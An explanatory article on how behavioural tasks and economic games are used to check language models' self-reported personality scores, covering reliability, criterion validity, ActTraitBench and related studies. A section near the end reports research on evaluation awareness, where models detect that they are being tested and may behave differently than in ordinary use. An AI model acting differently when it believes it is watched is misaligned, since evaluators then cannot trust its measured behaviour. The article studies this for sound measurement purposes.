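# Behavioural criterion tasks for validating language-model trait measures

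## What is a criterion task, and why does a questionnaire score need one?

Researchers who study the character of language models often borrow a method from personality psychology. They give a model a questionnaire about itself and turn the answers into scores for traits such as agreeableness or caution. The answers and scores are the model's self-report. A criterion task separately measures what the model does, so that researchers can check the self-report against the model's behaviour. The task may be a game about dividing money, a gamble, a set of ordinary requests whose replies people rate, or a job that the model carries out with software tools and that is recorded in a log.

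A model's questionnaire score can differ from how people rate its behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about the habits of AI assistants, and had 151 people rate a sample of the models' replies to everyday requests. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, scored far below the 25-model average on the questionnaire for guardedness, a readiness to refuse or hold back, but the human raters placed it slightly above the average.

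A user who wants to know whether the model will balk at an awkward request has good reason to prefer the ratings, because the raters read the kind of text that the user will get. But the ratings rest on replies to only 20 prompts, and the typical model's score comes from 37 ratings. Users should therefore consider how each score was produced before deciding which to believe, rather than prefer behaviour on principle.

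### From answers to a score

A personality questionnaire is a set of short statements, called items. The respondent rates how much they agree with each one, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One of Contreras's guardedness items reads "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse." A model receives the item as a prompt, with an instruction to reply with a single number.

Most studies of models, as Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, rely on questionnaires that psychologists designed for humans. The usual ones measure the Big Five, the standard description of human personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. OpenStax's *Big Five Scale description* gives a sample item for each from a short 20-item form:

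- openness: "Have a vivid imagination"
- conscientiousness: "Get chores done right away"
- extraversion: "Am the life of the party"
- agreeableness: "Sympathize with others' feelings"
- neuroticism: "Have frequent mood swings"

Questionnaire items about chores or parties don't apply to a language model, which is one reason Contreras wrote 300 new items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for.

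Agreeing with some items indicates less of the trait. The scoring key in Palacký University Olomouc's *Big Five Inventory* marks 16 of its 44 items for reversal, including "Tends to be lazy", which counts against conscientiousness. Suppose a respondent answers 4 to the item about chores and 2 to the item about laziness. The researcher subtracts the second answer from 6 to get 4, then averages the two for a score of 4. Reversal also keeps a respondent that agrees with everything from getting a high score. If it answers 4 to both items, the second answer becomes 2 and the score falls to 3, the middle of the scale.

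Models do tend to agree with questionnaire items regardless of content. When Contreras gave the 44-item inventory to the same 25 models, average scores on the ordinary and reversed extraversion items differed by 0.635 points, and the full scale's internal consistency was so low that Contreras kept only the ordinary items. Mistakes in reverse-scoring matter too. An earlier version of Contreras's analysis failed to reverse-score some items, and its guardedness score was negatively correlated with the correct one. Correcting the mistake eliminated a positive link between self-reported guardedness and behaviour.

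Because a model picks its words with some randomness, one answer per item is a poor sample. Contreras gave every model each item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation, then averaged the repetitions for each item and averaged across items. The guardedness scale has 16 items, so each model's score is based on 480 answers. To compare a model with the rest, researchers often express its score as the number of standard deviations from the group's average. If the group averages 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a model that scores 2.5 is at −2. Claude Opus 4.6 was at −1.98 on self-reported guardedness but at +0.27 on the human ratings.

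### Correlation and reliability

Comparing the two measures on a single model proves little, since any measure will misplace a few models. Researchers therefore check whether the two measures rank a group of models similarly, and summarise the result as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 (perfectly opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfect agreement).

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 by questionnaire score, they might rank 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, in the same order, on a behavioural measure. To calculate the correlation, we subtract the average rank of 3 from each model's two ranks and multiply the results. The products are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 4, which sum to 8. Identical rankings would give 10, so r = 8/10 = .8. If the behavioural ranks were 2, 4, 3, 1 and 5, the sum would be 3 and r would be .3.

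Five models make ten pairs. The questionnaire orders eight of them correctly in the first example and six in the second. Guessing would get five right on average. The second result matters because Zhao and colleagues put the usual human correlation between a self-reported trait and matching behaviour at around .30. A questionnaire that works about as well as human ones would therefore still often mislead someone choosing between two models.

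Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that repeats when someone measures again, from 0 to 1. Contreras estimated it by randomly splitting each model's human ratings into two halves, correlating the two sets of averages across the 25 models, and correcting for half the data being noisier than the whole. The correction is 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between halves, so a correlation of .45 gives .90/1.45, or .62. The result for guardedness was .62, which means that roughly 62 per cent of the variance between models in those ratings would repeat in new ratings of the same kind. The rest is noise from the raters or from the particular replies they read.

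For questionnaires, researchers more often report Cronbach's alpha, a reliability coefficient based on how strongly a scale's items correlate with each other. Contreras's guardedness scale reached .936, close to the maximum of 1, partly because it has many items. With 16 items, an average correlation of about .48 between pairs of items is enough to produce that alpha.

### Why consistent answers are not enough

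Scores on Contreras's questionnaire had an average correlation of .09 with human ratings of behaviour (95 per cent confidence interval −.07 to .18), even though the questionnaire is excellent by the usual internal standards. All five scales had an alpha of at least .93, and scores from the first 15 repetitions correlated at .965 or more with scores from the last 15.

A questionnaire score can be reliable without predicting behaviour, because reliability shows only that a model gives the same answers each time, not why it gives them. If training has taught a model to produce a certain description of a good assistant, it can repeat that description every time, however it then handles a request. Contreras proposes a mechanism of this sort, though the study did not test it. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models trained to follow instructions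 gave steadier self-reports than their base models, yet only about 24 per cent of the links between their traits and their behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction known from human studies, which is about what would be expected by chance.

In such cases the questionnaire lacks criterion validity, which is the degree to which a score is related to an external measure as it ought to be. McGraw Hill's *Psychological Testing and Assessment* defines a criterion as the standard against which one evaluates a test score, and this standard may be a specific behaviour. The idea is much older than language models. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) lists training grades and supervisor ratings among the criteria for tests of workers.

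Human personality questionnaires have a good deal of this evidence behind them. The University of Saskatchewan's textbook chapter *Personality* cites studies in which people's ratings of their own conscientiousness predicted their grades and work performance, and others that link self-rated personality to divorce and mortality. But a language model may give the same answer as a person for different reasons, so evidence from humans does not validate a questionnaire for use with models. Under professional testing standards, which the California State Personnel Board summarises for public employers, anyone who uses a test in a way that nobody has validated must justify the new use, with new evidence if necessary.

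Agreement between two questionnaires cannot replace that evidence. A model that scores high on extraversion in two inventories has described itself the same way in both, but it may not behave that way. The standards therefore list this convergent evidence separately from evidence that a test relates to a criterion. With models, even convergence can fail. Alongside the agreement items, Contreras wrote scenarios in which the model picks the reply it would be most likely to give. The two formats covered the same tendencies, but the average correlation between them was −.07. The scenarios are still self-report, because the model only indicates which reply it would give.

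### Where criterion tasks fit among psychology's kinds of evidence

Psychologists sort evidence about personality into four kinds. *Personality Data*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter by the psychologist David Funder, lists them as self-reports, reports from informants who know the person, life outcomes such as success in daily living, and direct observation of behaviour. Funder treats all four as clues that can be misread. He writes that observed behaviour appears objective, but is expensive to collect and its interpretation is uncertain.

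Most criterion tasks for language models measure observed behaviour. In an economic game, the model makes choices that affect its own and others' payoffs, such as how much of a sum to give away. In a risk-taking task, it chooses between safer and more dangerous options. Han and colleagues adapted the Columbia Card Task, in which the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards add to the winnings and bad ones subtract from them. Psychologists designed these tasks to bring out tendencies that might otherwise take months to observe. Unlike a person's move in the laboratory, a model's move is text written in reply to a prompt, just like its questionnaire answers, and usually no real money depends on it. The move counts as behaviour because it determines what happens in the game, whereas a questionnaire answer only describes the model.

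Agent transcripts come closer to observation in the field. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, and the transcript records its messages, reasoning and tool calls. Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 transcripts that other people had produced for other purposes, and drew traits from a sample of 27,803. The transcripts came from runs on public benchmarks, so the tasks were still tests, but nobody had designed them to test personality.

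Rated open-ended text is harder to classify because the reply is behaviour but the rating is somebody's judgement. Zhao and colleagues class ratings by an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's output, as informant reports. That label fits human raters loosely at best. Funder's informants are close acquaintances who can draw on hundreds of occasions, while each of Contreras's raters scored seven replies. However, Connelly and Ones (2010) included even strangers among the raters when they pooled 263 samples of people rated by others. It is probably sensible to treat the text as observed behaviour and the rater as an instrument that needs to be checked separately.

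None of the four families includes life outcomes. The nearest equivalent for an agent is whether its jobs succeed, but success depends heavily on skill, so it is a doubtful sign of character.

### What varies in the comparison

A correlation needs many pairs of scores. In human research, each pair nearly always comes from a different person. In studies of language models, the pairs may come from different models, or from a single model under different instructions or settings. Whatever differs from one pair to the next is the unit of comparison. The table gives an invented example for each unit, pairing self-reported caution on the 1-to-5 scale with the number of cards turned in a gamble, where fewer cards mean more caution.

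| What varies | Pairs of scores | Two of the pairs (caution; cards turned) | Question the correlation answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 25 models | Model A: 2.1; 20 cards. Model B: 4.0; 11 cards | Does a model with a higher score act more cautiously than other models? |
| The persona | 30 personas, one model | "Reckless gambler": 1.3; 27 cards. "Careful accountant": 4.8; 6 cards | When an instruction moves the score, does it move conduct as well? |
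| The sampling settings | 27 runs of one model (nine settings, three runs each) | One run: 3.4; 14 cards. Another run: 3.6; 15 cards | When the score drifts a little, does conduct drift with it? |

The first row is the design that Contreras used. In the second, the researcher writes persona prompts, which instruct the model to act as a person with a given character, and gives the model both the questionnaire and the task under each prompt. The third follows Han and colleagues, who ran every model three times under each combination of three general instructions and three temperatures (the temperature sets how random the choice of words is). They used the resulting 27 outputs per model to estimate the link between traits and behaviour for each model separately.

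These correlations measure different things, and one can be high while another is zero. A capable model may play the gambler and the accountant faithfully in both the questionnaire and the card game, which would push the correlation across personas towards its maximum. The same model's answers without a persona may still be no guide to how it compares with its competitors. Somebody choosing between two models for a job needs evidence of a correlation across models, while a researcher who wants a model to imitate thirty different survey respondents needs evidence of a correlation across personas.

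## What makes a criterion task valid?

If a questionnaire fails to predict what models do in a task, either the questionnaire or the task may be at fault. Psychologists have traditionally examined their tests more closely than their criteria. In *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, Brogden and Taylor (1950) complained that the profession insisted on validation but had put little effort into working out how to build a criterion. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024) still uses a list of criterion faults adapted from theirs. Most of these faults also appear in studies of language models.

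### Relevance, contamination and deficiency

A criterion task has to be relevant to the trait as the researcher defines it. Han and colleagues measured honesty by asking models factual questions and comparing each model's stated confidence with its accuracy. They describe this quality as epistemic honesty, or knowing what one knows, and the task suits that meaning. It would be the wrong criterion for a questionnaire about lying, because a model could do well on it and still deceive users about other things.

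Even a relevant task measures things other than the intended trait. SIOP defines criterion contamination as the introduction of extraneous elements into the criterion. In the Trust Game, for example, one player receives $10 and decides how much to send to another player, who may send some back. A large transfer could show trust, but a generous player would also send money expecting nothing back. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) therefore pairs the game with a Dictator Game, which is the same except that the recipient cannot return anything and the sender knows it. If a model sends $6 in the Trust Game and $5 in the Dictator Game, only the extra dollar is evidence of trust.

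Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, show how to make a rough estimate of contamination. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common. If a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is defined to exclude such knowledge, then at least 16 per cent of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant (.40² = .16). If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that takes some creativity to solve, at least about 36 per cent is relevant, although this figure is tentative because the two measures may share irrelevant variance too. The relevant share would then be between 36 and 84 per cent.

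A researcher could do the same with a gambling task and a mathematics benchmark, but the estimate would be very rough. With 25 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of .40 runs from about .01 to .69.

The opposite fault is deficiency, where a criterion omits something it should include. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared models' Big Five questionnaire scores with their decisions in 11 short tasks. The questionnaire divides agreeableness into three facets, but the tasks cover only compassion and trust. A model could therefore be curt with everyone without lowering its behavioural score for agreeableness.

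A task can also be deficient because it covers only one kind of situation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour, such as financial risk-taking and obedience. The model says what it would do itself in some scenarios, advises a user in others, and carries out a task in others. A model's profile across the 20 patterns correlated .76 on average between pairs of these settings, but only .63 between first-person choices and tasks. A researcher who relies on first-person scenarios will therefore miss part of how the model behaves when it carries out tasks.

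SIOP's list also includes unequal scale units and bad weighting. An extra ten points may represent a larger difference at the bottom of a scale than at the top, and a plain average gives a poor task as much weight as a good one.

### Reliability and spread

A criterion task must give similar results when researchers repeat it with different material. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) ran classic psychology experiments on open-weight models, and one experiment failed this requirement. In it, another agent either did the model an unrequested favour or did not, then made a costly request. With no persona assigned, the favour made the model more likely to comply in one version of the task (a ratio of 1.23) and less likely in another (0.77). Because the effect changed direction between versions, the task can't be used to rank models on reciprocity.

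Repeating an identical prompt is a weak check of reliability, because at a low temperature a model will give nearly the same answer every time. A better check is to split the items into halves and compare the results. Liu, Liu and colleagues did this within each setting and found an average correlation of .933 between the two halves. This shows that the highs and lows within a model's own profile repeat, but a correlation across models requires the differences between models to repeat, which the figure doesn't directly show.

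The models being compared also have to behave differently on the task. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a participant judges which line matches another after several accomplices have all given the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group. When Bose gave three models a textbook version of the task without naming the experiment, none of them ever conformed. A correlation can't be calculated from these results, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of each measure, and the standard deviation for conformity is zero. If one model had conformed once or twice, a correlation could be calculated, but it would depend almost entirely on those one or two chance responses.

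Persona prompts produce spread in behaviour, but sometimes only between extremes. In the reciprocity experiment, the model agreed to the costly request every time when Bose's prompt described it as warm and cooperative, and almost never when the prompt described it as sceptical and independent-minded. With only those two personas, questionnaire scores would correlate perfectly with behaviour if they differed at all in the right direction. That correlation would not show whether the questionnaire predicts behaviour for less extreme personas.

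### An independent method and a stated direction

The task has to be independent of the questionnaire, or the two may agree for reasons unrelated to the trait. Yang and colleagues normally gave models the questionnaire and the tasks in separate conversations. When they put both in the same conversation for seven models, the average disagreement between self-report and behaviour fell by about half. In the shared conversation, a model could see its questionnaire answers while making its decisions and match them. A researcher who used only the shared conversation might have mistaken the closer agreement for evidence that the questionnaire works.

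Personas can also break independence. One of Bose's persona prompts describes the model as "comfortable disagreeing with others", and the Asch task measures whether the model disagrees with others. It is hard to say whether such a result reflects agreeableness or obedience to a prompt that describes the measured behaviour. Bose therefore treats the persona results as effects of particular instructions.

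Researchers should also predict the direction of the relationship between trait and behaviour in advance. People tend to prefer a sure option when a choice is worded in terms of gains and to gamble when it is worded in terms of losses. The usual measure of this framing effect is the share choosing the sure option under the gain wording minus the share choosing it under the loss wording, and it is about .50 in humans. In Bose's textbook version, which named the experiment in the prompt, the effect was .62 with no persona and −.32 with the disagreeable persona. Without a prior prediction, a researcher could explain either sign as what a disagreeable character would do. Framing is therefore a bad criterion for agreeableness unless a theory predicts how the trait should change the effect.

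Han and colleagues took their expected directions from human studies before looking at the language models. They fitted a statistical model for each language model and task, then scored each trait 1 if its coefficient had the expected sign and 0 otherwise. Because the directions were fixed in advance, the results could be compared with a chance level of 50 per cent. Of the 12 language models, only Qwen3 235B was reliably above that level, at 82 per cent.

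### The criterion needs validating too

A criterion task is itself a measure, and it may be no better than the questionnaire it is meant to validate. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that treats the number of dots in a patient's drawing as a sign of compulsive rigidity. The researcher checks the test against a psychiatrist's ratings, but the psychiatrist has rated an easygoing patient as rigid partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The number of dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter. The ratings therefore need their own criterion, which would need another in turn. Cronbach and Meehl call this regress "infinite frustration".

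The regress doesn't matter when the criterion is what the user cares about. An employer who uses a block-stacking test to predict output cares about output itself and needs no theory of what it measures. Similarly, a company that wants to know whether an agent will delete files without permission can count such deletions in realistic work. But the regress matters again if the company concludes from those deletions that the agent is careless and expects it to be careless with customers too, because that is a claim about a trait, which one kind of mistake can't establish.

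For traits, Cronbach and Meehl recommend a network of predictions, called a nomological network. The researcher sets out how the trait should relate to observations and to other traits, then tests as many of those links as possible. In their example, a questionnaire thought to measure proneness to anxiety correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Academic ambition might explain that result, but it would not explain why the questionnaire also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .55 with how badly people think after painful electric shocks, and hardly at all with social class or career aims.

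None of these criteria is authoritative, but they are useful together because they have few sources of error in common. A shared error is therefore unlikely to explain why sweat, ratings by friends and performance after a shock all correlate with the questionnaire. Three economic games that all involve dividing $10 would be much weaker evidence.

A network can also provide evidence against a trait. If models had a general susceptibility to influence, a prompt that made a model less susceptible in one experiment should do so in others. In Bose's experiments, a disagreeable persona eliminated conformity, slightly weakened the pull of an irrelevant number on the model's estimates, and reversed the framing effect. Bose concludes that a single susceptibility score would average over different things. This seems right for the model tested, although most of the experiments used only gpt-oss-120B,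 an open-weight model from OpenAI.

Cronbach and Meehl also allow that a test may eventually become a better measure than the criterion used to validate it. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted thermometers partly because the readings agreed with those judgements. Thermometers then proved more consistent and fitted better with physical laws, so nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. A questionnaire for language models could in principle improve on the tasks that first validated it, but only if it also predicted further things. Researchers are a long way from that. They also lack an agreed theory of what agreeableness in a language model would cause, so when a prediction fails they can't easily tell whether the problem lies in the questionnaire, the task or the idea of the trait.

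### How ActTraitBench chose its tasks

ActTraitBench tries to address part of this problem by validating its tasks on people before giving them to models. Yang and colleagues wrote short scenarios for facets of the BFI-2, a Big Five questionnaire with 15 facets. The scenario for aesthetic sensitivity, a facet of openness, describes a plain but excellent cup that costs 99 points. The respondent says how many extra points, from 0 to 99, they would pay for an artistic version that works no better. A follow-up prompt asks for an explanation of about 50 words.

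GPT-5.4, as an LLM judge, scores the number and the explanation together from 1 to 5 for the facet. Its instructions include the scenario, the definition of the facet, a scoring guide and some of the BFI-2's items. To check the scores, four people rated 200 of the same responses, and 98.5 per cent of the judge's scores were within one point of the median human rating.

Yang and colleagues collected responses from people in China, who also completed the BFI-2. They used Spearman's rho, which compares rankings, to correlate each task's scores with self-report on the matching facet. If the correlation was not significant, they discussed and rewrote the task, then tried it again with more participants. After three rounds they had 11 tasks.

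| Trait | Facet | People | Rho with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Productiveness | 94 | .543 |
| Extraversion | Sociability | 94 | .526 |
| Conscientiousness | Organization | 47 | .411 |
| Openness | Aesthetic sensitivity | 94 | .406 |
| Openness | Curiosity | 94 | .356 |
| Extraversion | Assertiveness | 94 | .355 |
| Neuroticism | Depression | 94 | .325 |
| Neuroticism | Anxiety | 94 | .322 |
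| Neuroticism | Volatility | 47 | .300 |
| Agreeableness | Compassion | 94 | .276 |
| Agreeableness | Trust | 94 | .209 |

Before comparing models with people, Yang and colleagues adjust the judge's behavioural scores. They find each score's percentile among the judge's scores for that facet, then replace the score with the human questionnaire score at roughly the same percentile. This puts behaviour and self-report on the same scale and corrects for a judge that avoids extreme ratings.

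### What its gap score measures

Yang and colleagues measure how much each model's self-reports differ from its behaviour, and call the result the "knowledge–decision gap". They subtract the behavioural score from the self-reported score for each Big Five trait, square the five differences and average them, then average over three runs. A model that rated itself one point above its behaviour on every trait would have a gap of 1. The human gap is 0.445, and most of the 14 models have larger gaps, up to 2.170 for MiniMax M2.5.

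A low gap can be misleading, though. Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest of the four Qwen3 models in the study, has a gap of only 0.189, less than half the human figure. Its self-reported scores are 3.08, 3.00, 3.00, 3.00 and 3.17, all so close to the middle of the scale that they carry little information about the model. Its behavioural scores are also fairly close to the middle, so the gap has to be small. A respondent that scored exactly 3 on every self-report and behavioural measure would have a gap of zero. Yang and colleagues warn against interpreting this model's result as consistency.

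The same property penalises models that describe themselves in extreme terms. GLM-5 rated itself 1.08 for neuroticism, but its behavioural score was 3.39. This difference, squared and divided by five, accounts for about 1.07 of its total gap of 1.789.

The human gap of 0.445 is also less comparable to a model's gap than it looks. The human sample's average self-reported and behavioural scores differ by no more than 0.18 on any trait, and those averages alone would give a gap of about 0.014. Nearly all of the human gap must therefore come from individual differences between the two scores that go in opposite directions for different people and cancel out in the averages. A model's gap comes from three runs of one respondent, and much of it is often a consistent difference in one direction.

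Above all, the gap does not measure criterion validity. If every model overrated its agreeableness by one point, the gaps would be large, but the questionnaire would still rank the models perfectly. The correlations across Yang and colleagues' 14 models, calculated from their published trait scores, are .45 for conscientiousness, .08 for openness, −.10 for agreeableness, −.17 for extraversion and −.42 for neuroticism. None is statistically significant, since with 14 models a correlation must reach about .53. They provide no evidence that self-report ranks the models correctly, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest relationship.

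The size of a gap also varies between experiments. DeepSeek-V3.1 has a gap of 0.749 in the main results and 1.856 in the baseline of a later experiment, which used a single run. DeepSeek-V3 is above the human figure in the main results and below it in the later ones, so it would be unwise to conclude much from whether a particular model is above or below the human level. The ranking of the 13 models that appear in both is much steadier, with a rank correlation of about .90.

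### Does the human validation hold up?

Keeping only the tasks with significant correlations makes the remaining correlations look stronger than they are. With 94 people, a correlation must reach about .20 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and with 47 people about .29. If a task's true correlation with self-report is .15, it has roughly a 30 per cent chance of reaching significance in a sample of 94, and when it does, the observed correlation will average about .27. Tasks that miss significance by chance are revised and retested.

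The correlations for the trust task (.209) and the volatility task (.300, with 47 people) only just passed, and are the most likely to shrink in a new sample. Those for productiveness and sociability passed by a wide enough margin that some relationship almost certainly exists. Yang and colleagues counted only people who had completed the final version of a task, but this does not remove the effect of selection. They acknowledge the problem and leave a test on independent participants to future work, so the correlations remain unconfirmed.

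The procedure is also somewhat circular, because Yang and colleagues used self-report to choose the tasks and then used the tasks to judge self-report. If people describe their own trustfulness inaccurately, a task that measures it well might fail the selection, while one that reproduces their mistaken self-image might pass. The written explanations add to this risk, because someone who explains a decision by saying that they have always been tidy is describing themselves again, and the judge reads that description alongside questionnaire items. Correlating the 0–99 decisions alone with self-report would show how much the explanations contribute.

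This circularity should make self-report and behaviour agree more, so it probably doesn't explain the large gaps between them in models. It is a more serious problem for the claim that the tasks provide an independent standard.

The larger assumption is that a link found in people also holds in models. A person who pays extra for a beautiful cup sees it every day and has less to spend on other things. A model that offers points for the cup doesn't receive it or give up anything. Its answer may reflect what it has learned about sensible shoppers, so a model that writes with great feeling about poetry might still name a low price. Yang and colleagues state this assumption openly, but human data can't test it.

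In other experiments, models have not reliably behaved as people do. People who have already invested in a failing project are about 35 percentage points more likely to continue with it. Bose found essentially no such sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, whatever the wording or persona. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 12 well-established human studies for 10 models and found that the models' agreement with the human results was limited and inconsistent, and not reliably better in larger models. These studies compare average effects, so they don't directly test whether a trait predicts a choice. But if a task doesn't produce the usual human behaviour in a model, a researcher shouldn't assume that it measures the usual human trait.

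The missing evidence would have to come from models. For instance, researchers could check whether models that pay more for the artistic cup also choose more imaginative solutions in open-ended work, and whether the price they pay is unrelated to how well they do arithmetic. These relationships would form a small network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl recommended.

### What if the model recognises the test?

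A person in a psychology experiment usually doesn't know what the experimenter expects, but a language model may have read the original paper and many textbook summaries of it. If the model recognises the experiment, it may reproduce the famous result, or avoid it, for reasons unrelated to any trait.

To study this, Bose varied the prompt and the content. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the content was either the textbook version or an invented equivalent, such as matching strings of symbols instead of lines. When the prompt did not name the experiment, conformity in the Asch task was at or close to zero for all three models with both versions of the content. The table gives the percentage of critical trials on which each model conformed when the prompt named the experiment.

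| Model | No persona, textbook | No persona, invented | Agreeable persona, textbook | Agreeable persona, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 46.2 | 3.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.3 | 39.2 | 96.7 | 85.8 |

With the agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed on nearly half of the textbook trials but almost none of the invented ones. This looks like recall of a particular experiment. In gpt-oss-120B, the experiment's name alone was enough to produce conformity, and in some replies the model gave the correct answer, then overrode it to follow the group. A researcher who used only the named textbook version would have concluded that this model was extremely conformist.

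The framing effect in gpt-oss-120B also appeared only when the prompt named it, but it was larger with invented content (.79) than with the textbook scenario (.62). Memory of the published figure can't explain that difference. Naming the experiment made little difference to anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. The number didn't affect the model's estimate when the model could already answer correctly, but when the quantity was invented, the model more or less repeated the number.

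These results show that a label can change behaviour, but not that models recognise unlabelled experiments and adjust to them. The phrase "Asch conformity experiment" may simply act as an instruction to conform. Bose has not yet tried false labels, which would help separate the two explanations. Each experiment also used only one textbook scenario and one invented scenario. The Llama models sometimes failed the symbol-matching task even without a group to mislead them.

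HumanStudy-Bench offers some evidence that models don't always imitate the results of studies they recognise. Liu, Shang and colleagues found that paraphrasing and anonymising the materials changed the models' scores by at most 5.2 points, and that models recognised the Trust Game but still failed to reproduce the human results. However, these checks covered only some of the studies, and scores that were already low may have had little room to fall.

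A model may also realise that it is being tested without knowing which test it is taking. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which from ordinary use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more likely to be an evaluation than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The models scored between .76 and .89, compared with .50 for guessing, and the newest release from each of the three commercial developers scored highest in its family.

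Asking models whether a prompt is an evaluation measures whether they can tell, but not how often they make this distinction unprompted. Their internal activity suggests that they represent the distinction even when nobody asks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to separate evaluation prompts from ordinary ones in all six models tested, with an AUROC above .70. The cues seem to differ with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that small models react to a few telltale phrases, while models of around 12 billion parameters show more reasoning about the context and more memory of benchmarks.

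There is some evidence that this awareness affects behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signals associated with it changed how models behaved in safety tests. In a criterion task, it could lower or raise the correlation between questionnaire scores and behaviour. If a model behaves unusually well in a game because it treats the game as a test, its behaviour may not match its questionnaire score. But if it also treats the questionnaire as a test, the two may agree while both misrepresent how it behaves in ordinary use.

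One response is to choose tasks that developers had no reason to train for. Han and colleagues adapted psychological experiments instead of using common AI benchmarks partly for this reason. Cronbach and Meehl argue that a test is a poor measure of intellectual ability if coaching raises a pupil's score without improving the pupil's schoolwork. Training a model on a safety benchmark could likewise improve its score without changing how it treats users. But classic experiments only partly solve the problem, since a task that was never a training target may still appear often in the training text.

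New scenarios help with that, at least until they also end up in training data. Liu, Liu and colleagues also made both options in their scenarios sensible, so a model that treats a scenario as a test has no obviously virtuous answer to give. One choice, for example, is between sorting material into fixed categories first and starting with a loose arrangement.

Researchers can also give every model both a familiar and a disguised version of the task and check whether the models keep the same order, which is what matters for criterion validity. Bose and HumanStudy-Bench mostly report how far average behaviour moves. A large shift in the average would not affect a correlation if every model shifted equally, but even a small shift could ruin the correlation if the models changed order.

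## What do economic games measure when a language model plays them?

Economists and psychologists use economic games to study traits such as generosity and trust. The games are easy to give to a language model and to score, because the rules fit into a short prompt and the answer is a number or a choice between two options. However, the same move can have several motives.

### The games and their scores

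The table lists the most common games, the trait that researchers usually infer from each score, and another possible reason for the same behaviour.

| Game and role | Decision | Score | Taken to show | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | Divide a sum with someone who must accept the result | Share given away | Altruism or fairness | Habit of splitting equally |
| Ultimatum game, proposer | Divide a sum with someone who can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing | Share offered | Fairness | Fear of rejection |
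| Ultimatum game, responder | Accept or reject the offer | Lowest offer accepted | Willingness to punish unfairness | Spite, if the player rejects |
| Trust game, first player | Send money that triples on the way to another player | Amount sent | Trust | Generosity or a taste for risk |
| Trust game, second player | Return any part of the tripled money | Share returned | Trustworthiness | Generosity |
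| Public goods game | Pay into a common fund that grows and is then split equally | Contribution | Cooperation | Belief that others will contribute |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate or defect, at the same time as another player | Rate of cooperation | Cooperation | Belief about what the other will do |

The public goods game sets a player's own interest against the group's. In the version that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) used in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, four players have £10 each, and whatever they put into a common fund is doubled and split equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with £20. If one player contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, the fund doubles from £30 to £60 and pays each player £15. The player who kept the £10 then has £25, and the others have £15.

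The prisoner's dilemma creates the same conflict between two players. In *Predictive Validity of LLM Personality Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2026) gave language models a version in which two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, but both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

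A trait can affect play only if the game gives players an opportunity to express it. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, call these opportunities affordances. In the dictator game, a greedy player can exploit the recipient, who cannot reject the split. An equally greedy proposer in the ultimatum game may offer half to avoid a rejection, so a fair offer is weaker evidence of a fair character in that game than in the dictator game.

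### How well does personality predict play in people?

Thielmann and colleagues pooled 770 studies that compared 51 personality traits with behaviour in six games: the five in the table and a game about using up a shared resource. The average correlations ran from −.18 to .26, so even the most predictive trait accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variance in play (.26² = .07). A questionnaire for language models that correlated .25 with play would therefore predict it about as well as the best human questionnaires do. A smaller meta-analysis with the same main title, *Personality and prosocial behavior*, pooled 15 experiments with nearly 2,500 people. Agreeableness and openness predicted prosocial play, but the other three Big Five traits did not.

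One reason for the low figures is that a single game is a narrow sample of behaviour. According to Thielmann and colleagues, people who repeat a game behave fairly consistently, with a reliability of about .70 to .80, but their behaviour in two different games correlates only about .40. If four games all correlate .40 with one another, their average measures what they have in common with a reliability of (4 × .40)/(1 + 3 × .40), or .73, compared with .40 for a single game. This is a good reason not to call a model prosocial based on the dictator game alone.

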